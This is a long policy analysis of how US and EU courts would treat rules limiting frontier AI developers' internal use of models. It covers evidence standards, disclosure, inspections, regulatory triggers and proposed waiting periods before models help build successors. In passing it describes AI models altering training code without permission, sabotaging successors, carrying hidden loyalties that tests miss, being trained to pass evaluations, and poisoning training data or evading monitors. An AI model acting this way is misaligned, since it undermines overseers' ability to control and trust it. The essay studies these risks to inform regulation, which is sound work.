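Courts are most lenient when an agency makes scientific predictions in its own field. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Baltimore G. & E. Co. v. NRDC* (1983), environmentalists challenged an assumption that nuclear waste in permanent storage would leak nothing. The justices unanimously accepted the assumption, although nobody had yet built such a store. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had described how it might be wrong, for example if a geological fault or a meteor strike let water in. The commission also used the assumption only for a limited purpose, and offset it by assuming that all the volatile material would escape before the store was sealed. An AI regulator that published the range of its forecasts and the evidence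 that would change them would be in a stronger legal position than one that gave a single confident figure.

An agency still has to connect its evidence to its decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. Officials doubted that the belts would save many lives because passengers could detach them, but they hadn't explained why they didn't require belts that nobody could detach. In a brief, the Justice Department interpreted the ruling as accepting that uncertainty can be a good enough reason not to put a safety standard into effect. The agency must still explain how the uncertainty led to that choice.

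Courts can uphold a rule even when data is missing. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to relax limits on media ownership, although the commission had poor data on how this would affect women and minority owners. The justices said agencies have no general duty to commission their own studies. According to The Regulatory Review's *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (2021), the commission had repeatedly asked for relevant information and received little.

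This helps a regulator that knows less than the developers do, because they can't easily withhold their data and then complain that the agency didn't have it, provided the agency asked for it. In the Benzene case, an appeals court had also faulted OSHA for banning skin contact with the chemical when a simple test could have shown whether skin absorbed it. The Supreme Court didn't decide that point. If an AI regulator could settle a question cheaply by testing a model, it should expect judges to ask why it hadn't.

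### Power from Congress

Courts will strike down a rule that the agency had no power to make, even if the evidence for it is good. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to cut power-station emissions partly by shifting generation from coal to gas and renewables. It held, six to three, that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court ruled that courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute just because it is reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they can still find that Congress left a choice to the agency.

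*Ethyl* could well be decided the same way today. The decision might look weaker now because the judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger", but they also said that reading was correct. Courts also still defer to agencies on facts and predictions.

Congress has not yet passed a law that expressly lets an agency limit how developers use AI internally. An agency could try to rely on an older law, such as the ban on unfair business practices, but judges would probably regard industry-wide limits on research as a major question.

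A statute that names the risk removes this problem. If Congress itself prohibited developers from letting untested models change training code without human review, a court wouldn't ask it for studies or a record of public comments. Judges normally require little more than a plausible connection between a law's means and its ends (Ponomarenko, 2020). In 1955 the Supreme Court used this test to uphold a state law that limited opticians' ability to replace broken glasses. Congress can also decide how to weigh costs. In 1981 the Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust after accepting that Congress had already done so in the statute.

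Most AI bills let an agency fill in the details, so the agency would have to meet the statute's test with evidence. Congress also has to give the agency enough guidance. In the Benzene case, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Justice William Rehnquist thought the law said too little about how the Secretary of Labor should choose a limit. Only Rehnquist took that view, but a bill that simply told an agency to "prevent dangerous AI research" would invite the same objection. Judges also look harder at any law that burdens speech, and developers might argue that training code is speech.

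### The European test

EU institutions can act on uncertain evidence under the precautionary principle, within limits the European Commission set out in a February 2000 communication. The principle applies when a scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but can't determine how large the risk is. Measures should be proportionate, consistent with similar measures, and open to review as knowledge improves. Officials can also make producers responsible for supplying the missing evidence.

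EU judges applied similar limits in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). In 1998 the EU had banned farmers from adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make livestock grow faster, because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people. Its own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk. Pfizer challenged the ban and lost. The court held that EU institutions can't act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning scientifically unverified conjecture, but don't have to wait for proof that the danger is real. They could depart from the committee's advice if they gave scientific reasons of comparable weight. Their evidence included a Danish experiment on rats.

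The result resembles *Ethyl*, although the European court put more emphasis on a scientific assessment before the decision. A limit on internet access during hacking tests would easily meet the standard, since models have already broken into other organisations' systems. A rule on hidden loyalties would be harder to justify, but experiments in which researchers planted a loyalty and ordinary tests missed it would help to show that the risk was more than conjecture.

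### Reports that companies can refuse to write

A regulator might try to fill gaps in the evidence by ordering companies to report more, but the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are most lenient when a business must give its customers purely factual, uncontroversial information. They apply intermediate scrutiny to other commercial disclosures, which requires the government to show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and compels no more speech than necessary. They apply strict scrutiny to disclosures that aren't commercial speech, and few laws survive it.

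Two Californian cases in 2026 applied these tests. The first was over a state law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while xAI's lawsuit continued. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people choose between models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually succeed. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and seemed sceptical of the company (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026).

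The second case concerned climate reporting but may matter more for AI. On 9 November a Ninth Circuit panel considered two California laws and allowed the state to make large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It held that the state probably can't make them report emissions from suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of their climate-related financial risks. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges distinguished facts about past operations from predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes their view that the law on risk assessments made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question".

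The ruling is provisional, and the panel split two to one. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would also have blocked all the emissions reporting, reasoning that a disclosure isn't commercial speech just because investors might find it useful.

The distinction between facts and predictions creates a problem for rules on catastrophic risk, because an order to state how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe would require the kind of judgement the Ninth Circuit distrusted. California's SB 53 is less vulnerable to this objection because it requires companies to summarise assessments they have already made, but those assessments still contain predictions. Keeping reports confidential may not solve the problem. In 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess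 whether their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the state would have kept the reports confidential.

Factual questions are legally safer. A regulator could ask how many internal models a company runs, what permissions they have, what share of changes to training code a person reviewed, and what incidents occurred. Even these questions carry some risk, because an unreleased model has no customers who would benefit from the information. But businesses already give regulators many factual reports, such as logs of workplace injuries, and courts rarely treat these reports as a free-speech problem.

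### Entering the building and keeping secrets

The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches also protect businesses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. The warrant is fairly easy to get because inspectors don't have to suspect a violation. They can instead show that they chose the site under a neutral general plan.

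The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car junkyard. AI development would be hard to add while it is so lightly regulated. The Court also held that a business must normally have a chance to contest a demand for records before officials punish it for refusing. A statute on AI inspections should therefore let judges issue warrants quickly and require companies to preserve their logs while they object. Congress might also require companies to consent to a resident inspector when they register, though courts have not decided whether that would be valid for AI.

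Companies can also claim that a disclosure takes their property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned pesticide data that companies had to submit to the EPA to sell their products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation for revealing them. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for submitted data that a company marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. For data submitted after 1978, the law specified what the EPA could disclose, so disclosures within those limits were not takings.

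The safest course for an AI law is to specify at the start who will see each kind of information and when the agency may publish it. A government that promised secrecy, as California did for SB 53's summaries, might have to pay companies if it later published what they had already sent.

A court can block a disclosure demand even when its terms are clear. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' secret ingredients. But a company that objects to disclosure must identify its secrets specifically. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that in xAI's case, Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found the company's claims too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries.

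### A ban based on forecasts and two insiders

Suppose a federal agency bans frontier developers from using any unreleased model to write or edit the code that trains later models. The agency relies on forecasts that such models might sabotage their successors, and on accounts from two employees of one company who say a model altered training code without permission. The rule also requires developers to report on internal use every quarter and to estimate their models' chance of causing a catastrophe. Inspectors may enter without a warrant, and the agency will publish everything it receives.

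If the agency relied on a general consumer-protection law, the ban would almost certainly fail at the first step, however good the evidence. The other measures would need their own legal basis. Suppose instead that Congress had let the agency restrict internal AI use that "endangers the public" and had separately authorised reports and inspections.

Under *Ethyl*, the agency could then rely on forecasts, and the more severe the possible harm, the lower the probability it would have to show. It would need to support the forecasts with reasons and data that a judge could follow. A survey percentage alone would look like a guess. If the statute said "significant risk" instead, the agency would have to show that such a risk was more likely than not, which would be much harder with this evidence.

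Both insiders work at the same company, so their accounts are weak evidence about other developers. Courts also expect an agency to disclose the data it relies on so that companies can respond, which is difficult if the insiders want to stay anonymous. The agency should use their accounts to find the logs. If the logs confirm that a model altered the code, the agency can cite them without naming anyone, and this documented near-miss would be its strongest evidence.

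Even then, the total ban would probably fail for the same reason as the seat-belt decision. Human review of each change is an obvious alternative, and the agency would have to explain why it wasn't enough. The ban would also stop models from writing routine code that engineers check anyway.

| Part of the rule | Likely result under the specific statute | Change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all AI-written training code | Probably fails | Require human review of changes by untested models, and reconsider after a year |
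| Quarterly facts about internal use | Probably stands | Ask for counts, permissions and incidents |
| Estimate of the chance of catastrophe | Probably fails, at least in the Ninth Circuit | Ask for test results and the methods behind them |
| Entry without a warrant | Fails | Let a judge issue warrants under a neutral inspection plan |
| Publication of everything | Stands in part, but may require compensation for trade secrets | State beforehand what will stay confidential |

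In the EU, the ban would face much the same difficulty. Officials would need a scientific assessment before acting, and the *Pfizer* judgment suggests that unverified forecasts wouldn't be enough. Confirmed logs might be enough, especially for a temporary measure.

The agency should also state that each part of its rule can operate without the others. The climate ruling left a lower court to decide whether California's emissions law could survive without its invalid part, and WilmerHale warns that the valid reporting duties could be struck down too. If judges rejected the ban on AI-written code but kept the quarterly reports, the agency would still receive the evidence it needed to write a better ban.

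## Thresholds that turn uncertain information into a legal duty

A restriction that would survive in court still needs a trigger, a fact that makes it apply. Ideally the trigger would be danger itself, but nobody can measure danger directly, so laws use something measurable that tends to accompany it. For internal work, the trigger must also apply to a model that only its developer has seen.

### Computing power used in training

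The most common trigger is the number of calculations used to train a model. The July US House text of the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers count the operations themselves and can estimate the total before training starts. The FRONTIER Act treats a company as a frontier developer once it has begun training such a model, so legal duties can apply before there is a finished model to test.

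Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that no research shows models becoming especially dangerous at 10^26 training operations. Supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, defended its use of that threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Critics expected falling costs to bring ordinary models over the threshold, so a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

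In September 2024, shortly before the veto, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which owed much of its improvement to reinforcement learning and to working for longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it was better than many larger models at mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of skill for relatively little computing, so a model can become much stronger without crossing the threshold. The computing used to run a finished model doesn't count toward the threshold, so a developer can also get better results by letting the same model think for longer, or by setting hundreds of copies to work on parts of a problem, without raising its training total.

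The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, which helps, but developers still have to decide what belongs in the total. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and another 10^25 to have older models write training examples. The total is 9.5 × 10^25 without the examples and 1.05 × 10^26 with them, and the bill doesn't mention such examples. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same question about failed runs that a company restarts from an earlier copy. States that use the same threshold could answer these questions differently, and developers would have reason to prefer answers that keep them below it.

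Automated research makes the count even less useful. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, the company can use that design to train a stronger successor with less computing, and the successor might not be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should inherit its predecessor's legal status. They find no simple test, because people and uncovered models may also have contributed to the discovery.

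### Company size and spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company instead. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve one product at a time because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

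Spending is fairly easy to check because accountants already audit it, and officials don't need to know anything about a company's models. A rule triggered by spending can also cover hazards that don't belong to any one model, such as a stolen training method or a saboteur on the staff. It also avoids having to decide whether a modified model counts as new, the test that lets gradual changes escape the state laws.

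A company might try to stay under the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have ways to look through such arrangements. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious when only five to ten American companies are at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act adds together the figures for a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months and recalculates them on the first day of each month.

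The bill has three tiers. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must report incidents and publish a report when it releases a model. Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish a safety framework, register, hire an auditor and send the quarterly summaries on internal use. Very large developers, whose revenue and AI spending both meet higher thresholds, also need a licensed verifier.

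The revenue conditions create a gap for in-house work. A laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors, spent it on training and sold nothing would meet the spending threshold but might not meet the revenue threshold. In that case, it would have to report incidents, but not register or send summaries of the risks from internal use. A company that keeps all its models in-house could therefore have the fewest duties. SB 53 has a similar gap because it counts only developers with annual revenue above $500 million as large. Congress could drop the revenue condition, since the $1 billion spending threshold already excludes small companies.

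Size triggers would also miss smaller companies if dangerous skills spread to cheap models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. A company's size doesn't identify which of its projects is dangerous. Spending is therefore a good trigger for reports, tests and inspections but a poor one for a ban.

### Tested capability

A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model can do something specified. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, has several. One applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Kwon and Casper suggest that laws could use sophisticated deception, or a model's ability to operate on its own beyond set limits, as triggers.

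A capability threshold tracks danger much more closely than a count of computing operations, but it is hard to turn into a legal test. Anthropic says it can't yet be highly specific about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It relies on reasoned arguments, and accepts that people will disagree about what makes a good one. That uncertainty may be tolerable in a voluntary policy, but a court would be reluctant to fine a company for crossing a threshold that nobody could identify beforehand.

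The developer usually runs the tests, and Kwon and Casper warn that it might train its models to pass them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous abilities to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. If a model is unreleased, officials would depend on the developer to disclose that it exists and to report its test results.

The FRONTIER Act leaves much of the choice of risk thresholds to developers, which must identify them in their own frameworks and can later change them. Anthropic put five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect between February and July 2026, with the largest change in February. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the old policy specified the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause development. The new one separates Anthropic's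 own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Under the bill, a developer that significantly changed its framework would have 30 days to publish a justification but wouldn't need permission. The framework would still have to meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary.

### What a model does and what it can reach

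Kwon and Casper suggest imposing duties on a company when its model does consequential work that the company relies on, can access sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. A company couldn't avoid such a rule by calling the work research. The rule would also apply to a model that no outsider had seen, from the day the model got access to training code.

They concede that companies would have to report these facts themselves and that regulators couldn't easily verify them. This is a serious weakness for a threshold based on "reliance", which is a matter of degree. It matters less for access, because permissions leave records. A statute could list the permissions that count, and it should include indirect access through another program or model. Otherwise a company could deny a model access to the training code but connect it to a tool that has access.

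Kwon and Casper offer as an alternative a limit on running a model, under which safety duties would begin after a set amount of use. Suppose a model needs two trillion operations to process each token (a word or part of a word), and the limit is 10^23 operations, or 50 billion tokens. Thirty researchers, each using 100 million tokens a day through agents, would reach the limit in about 17 days, while 3,000 employees, each using 200,000 tokens a day for email, would take about 83. The limit would apply to the researchers' more sensitive work first, but only because it happens to use more tokens.

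The limit would also restrict how much the company could do with the model before it had the required security. But an agent with access to a password might need only a few thousand tokens to steal something, so a usage limit should supplement rules on access, not replace them.

### Rate of progress

The last trigger concerns how fast a company's models are improving. A sudden acceleration suggests that AI is doing much of the research and that safety work may not keep up. Anthropic's policy includes such a threshold. One way the company can meet it is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.

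The other is "dramatic acceleration". For this to apply, Anthropic must "observe or expect" its models to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

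Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of training methods, a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the rate of progress.

METR had thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models already met this threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't, according to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). thezvi records that after METR published its estimate of the acceleration on 5 November, Ajeya Cotra of METR said the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy.

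Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and its position changed across three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but it still said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control. The company didn't expect that it could safely let Claude design its successors without meaningful human oversight.

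On 9 November, the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2 said Anthropic didn't think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the third version of the prospectus said Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The new version also dropped the sentence about not having designated any current model. Zinner points out that the two documents are compatible, because the system card assessed a single model and the prospectus concerned the direction of the company's research.

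There are good reasons to act on expectations. Anthropic says in its filing that much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Test scores measure a model after the research that produced it is over, so a company that waits for them will make its safety decisions late. Anthropic had already failed to notice one acceleration until after it happened.

Outsiders can't check this expectation. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give a date or the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing. Anthropic's forecast counted against its own interest, which makes it more believable. But a company that wanted to avoid a duty could just as easily forecast a slowdown, and outsiders couldn't contradict it.

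A company could also manipulate the choice of baseline. Suppose its models improved by 1 unit a year before AI helped much, by 1.5 units in 2025, and now improve by 2.2. Compared with the first rate, progress is more than twice as fast. If the company can argue that AI contributed little to the 2025 speed-up, the baseline rises to 1.5 and progress is only about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how debatable AI's contribution can be. The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but also believed its models had been a key factor in the faster trends continuing through the period the report covered.

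A law could set the baseline and require each large developer to file numerical forecasts confidentially every quarter. The duty would begin when either the measured rate or the forecast rate crossed the threshold. Officials could compare old forecasts with later results and trust a developer's forecasts less if it kept underestimating.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic planned ambitious security projects, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and better internal searches for ways around its safeguards. It also planned to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and have outsiders review its reports on all this work. The public first learned of the decision from a document written for investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November.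 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat. The reporting section of the FRONTIER Act's July text wouldn't have required Anthropic to notify the government separately.

### Choosing between the triggers

| Trigger | What someone has to measure | Who measures it | Easiest way to evade it | Does it work for an unseen model? |
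|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computing | Operations used in training | Developer; power and chip records give a rough check | Use a more efficient method or a favourable way of counting | Yes, even before training ends |
| Company size | Spending and revenue | Developer and its accountants | Divide the company; sell nothing, if revenue counts | Yes, but it doesn't identify the risky model |
| Tested capability | Performance on dangerous tasks | Usually the developer | Don't test, or train the model for the test | Only if another rule makes the developer test |
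| Function | Tasks and permissions | Developer; an inspector can check the logs | Give access indirectly | Yes, if the company keeps logs |
| Rate of progress | Improvement against a baseline | Developer, sometimes with an outside evaluator | Choose the baseline or the forecast | Yes, if the figures include unreleased models |

These triggers work better in sequence than as alternatives. Spending can determine which companies must register, keep logs and test their models. Access to training code or the internet can then determine when a particular model needs restrictions, and its test results can determine how strict they are. A doubling in the rate of progress isn't specific to any one model, so it could trigger more frequent inspections across the whole company.

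### Making silence count against the company

Any of these triggers can fail if the developer withholds the measurement. A law can address this with a presumption, a conclusion that officials accept until somebody disproves it. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, but lets the provider argue that its model is an exception. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

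A law on internal use could presume that a model had passed a capability threshold if its developer didn't file the required test results. In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately explained why silence can reveal bad news. Suppose five developers have models with danger levels from 1 to 5. Each developer knows its own level and can stay silent, but can't lie because officials can check. If all of them are silent, officials assume the average, 3, so the developers at levels 1 and 2 gain by disclosing. The average among the rest is then 4, so the developer at level 3 discloses too. That raises the average to 4.5, so the developer at level 4 also discloses. Only the developer at level 5 is still silent, and officials can infer its level.

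The argument depends on developers losing little by disclosing and on officials being able to check what they disclose. Disclosure can expose trade secrets, though confidential filing removes much of that risk. Officials must also know that the developer has the information. Suppose 100 developers are spread evenly over the five danger levels, and half have never tested their models. The untested models have an average danger of 3. If developers that tested and found a 4 or a 5 also stay silent, the silent group's average is about 3.4, so a developer at level 5 looks much safer by saying nothing.

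Penalising developers for what they know makes this worse, because some would rather not find out. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give developers "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating them, even though the public relies on developers for most of what it knows. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents has a milder version of this problem, because the 72 hours may never begin for a company that never reads its logs. Congress could start the deadline from the time the company would have found the incident if it had done the monitoring that the law required.

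The duty to test should begin with an event that the company can't easily avoid, such as passing a spending limit or giving a model access to training code. A missing result should have at least the same consequences as a bad one. If a bad result means isolating the model from the internet, a missing result should too, and only a company that didn't test should be fined. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, goes further by barring companies from making or importing a tonne or more of a substance in a year, even if they sell none, unless they register it and supply data. Product research can get a temporary exemption.

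American courts accept presumptions that have a rational connection to the facts behind them. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a rule presuming that a miner with black lung disease who had worked ten years in coal mines got the disease there, unless someone proved otherwise. Presuming that a model is dangerous because a company refuses to file test results has a weaker basis, since the company may be protecting its secrets. This presumption would be easier to defend if filing were confidential and the only consequences were temporary precautions. After the Benzene case, it would be much safer legally if Congress wrote it into the statute than if an agency adopted it alone.

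### Changing a threshold after the law has passed

Any compute threshold in a statute will go out of date. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Cheaper chips create the opposite problem, because more companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations even when a run of that size no longer produces a model near the frontier.

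The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase is justified, and publish the reasons. A change takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations.

This one-way power fits badly with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the computing threshold, since smaller training runs can produce equally dangerous models. If a review found that the threshold should be lower, the Under Secretary would have to wait for Congress to change it.

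The restriction is defensible because it stops an agency from extending its own reach to small companies, which critics of AI regulation fear, and Congress can still lower the thresholds itself. But the bill could allow reductions within limits. For example, it could let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold to 10^25 and no further, while the spending tests continued to protect small companies. The system in Europe is more flexible because the European Commission can move the EU's 10^25 threshold in either direction through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

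Expiry dates force the government to decide whether to keep a restriction, which a periodic review may not do. They suit restrictions based on forecasts, because the government must show that its evidence has improved before it can renew them. But they can also end a useful rule for reasons unrelated to evidence. Three American surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate failed to agree on renewing them. Reporting and testing duties should therefore outlast the restrictions they support, so that the government still has this source of evidence when it decides whether to renew.

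## Limits on using a new model to build its successor

A developer can use a new model to build its successor the day training ends, and outsiders would not see the work or any faults the model passed on. In late 2026, proposals for restricting this work became specific. Anthropic's chief executive suggested a waiting period, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a shared ceiling on capability, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the public should have access to the model during the wait.

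### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) lists five principles for a federal law on companies at or near the frontier. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models.

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or to make chips compute more efficiently. At the other end, a future model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human taking part or understanding the work. Amodei thinks this "full RSI" may become possible soon and that no company should attempt it. The proposed law would set a limit between these extremes by making developers wait before using a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to enhance future frontier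 models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage at length. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could later lengthen it substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. People would have time to study a new model before it influenced the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei's first essay on the subject, argues that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, but that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong.

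Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, again with safety and security work exempt. Häggström, a mathematician who wants the company to stop altogether, calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations, and nothing else advances during the waits, the rule delays the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation for a 90-day wait gives 540 days, about a year and a half. Amodei rejects a full stop because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and safe development seems possible. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders disagree and have a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

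Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The figure doesn't show how serious the issues were, but with that many to fix, the company had a lot of security work left to do.

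### How much a wait would slow development

Suppose a company takes four months to develop each generation of models, so it produces three a year. If it must wait three months before starting work on the next generation, the cycle grows to seven months and it produces about 1.7 generations a year (12 / 7).

That is the largest effect the wait could have at this pace, because staff would really carry on with older models. Let f be the speed of research with the older models as a share of its speed with the new one. During a wait of W months, the company gets through fW months' worth of work. A cycle that would otherwise take D months then takes

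D + (1 − f)W

months, as long as the older models can't finish the job before the wait ends. The table shows generations per year when D is four months.

| Length of wait | No work during the wait (f = 0) | Older models half as fast (f = 0.5) | Older models 80% as fast (f = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The last column is probably closest to the current situation. METR found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. If new models caused all of it and three generations contributed equally, each generation made research about 26% faster than the one before, which puts f at 0.79. A 90-day wait would then cut the number of generations by about 13%. A company could recover some of that loss by training each generation for longer and on more chips, so that each was a bigger improvement.

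The wait matters much more if development speeds up sharply. If each model halved the time needed to build the next, from four months to two, then one, then two weeks, the times would add up to eight months. Without a rule, the company would in theory produce an endless number of generations by then. Chip shortages would stop it long before that, but it would still move very fast. With a three-month wait and no work in the meantime, it would finish two generations in the first year and could never exceed four a year after that. If older models carried on the work during each wait, it would finish five in the first year. Progress would still accelerate, but each speed-up would come at least three months after the model that made it possible. The wait therefore protects against a sharp speed-up while causing little delay at today's pace, though the protection is weak if the work can continue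 without the newest model.

### Requiring public use during the wait

Two days after Amodei's essay, Patel (2026) endorsed the waiting period in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, but proposed amending it so that a developer couldn't use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Before releasing the model, the developer could take the time it needed to make it honest and to build filters against bioweapons and cyberattacks. Patel also suggested that released models might refuse to do frontier machine learning research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them for it while American companies waited.

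Without such limits, Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. Releasing a model takes filters, user interfaces, cloud partners, lawyers and extra training for things like slide design, none of which helps a company's own research. Each release may also provoke a backlash if it threatens more jobs, while internal research doesn't. Public use during the wait would show people and governments what is coming, let developers find and fix faults, and make it harder for one company to pull far ahead in secret.

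The main argument for these limits is that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use in building its successor. Patel considers the data centre where AI agents build the next model the most dangerous place to put agents that nobody fully trusts. If a company's monitors can't catch the model helping a stranger make a weapon, nobody should rely on them to catch agents poisoning training data or leaving holes in a sandbox for the next model to exploit. Patel concludes that the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

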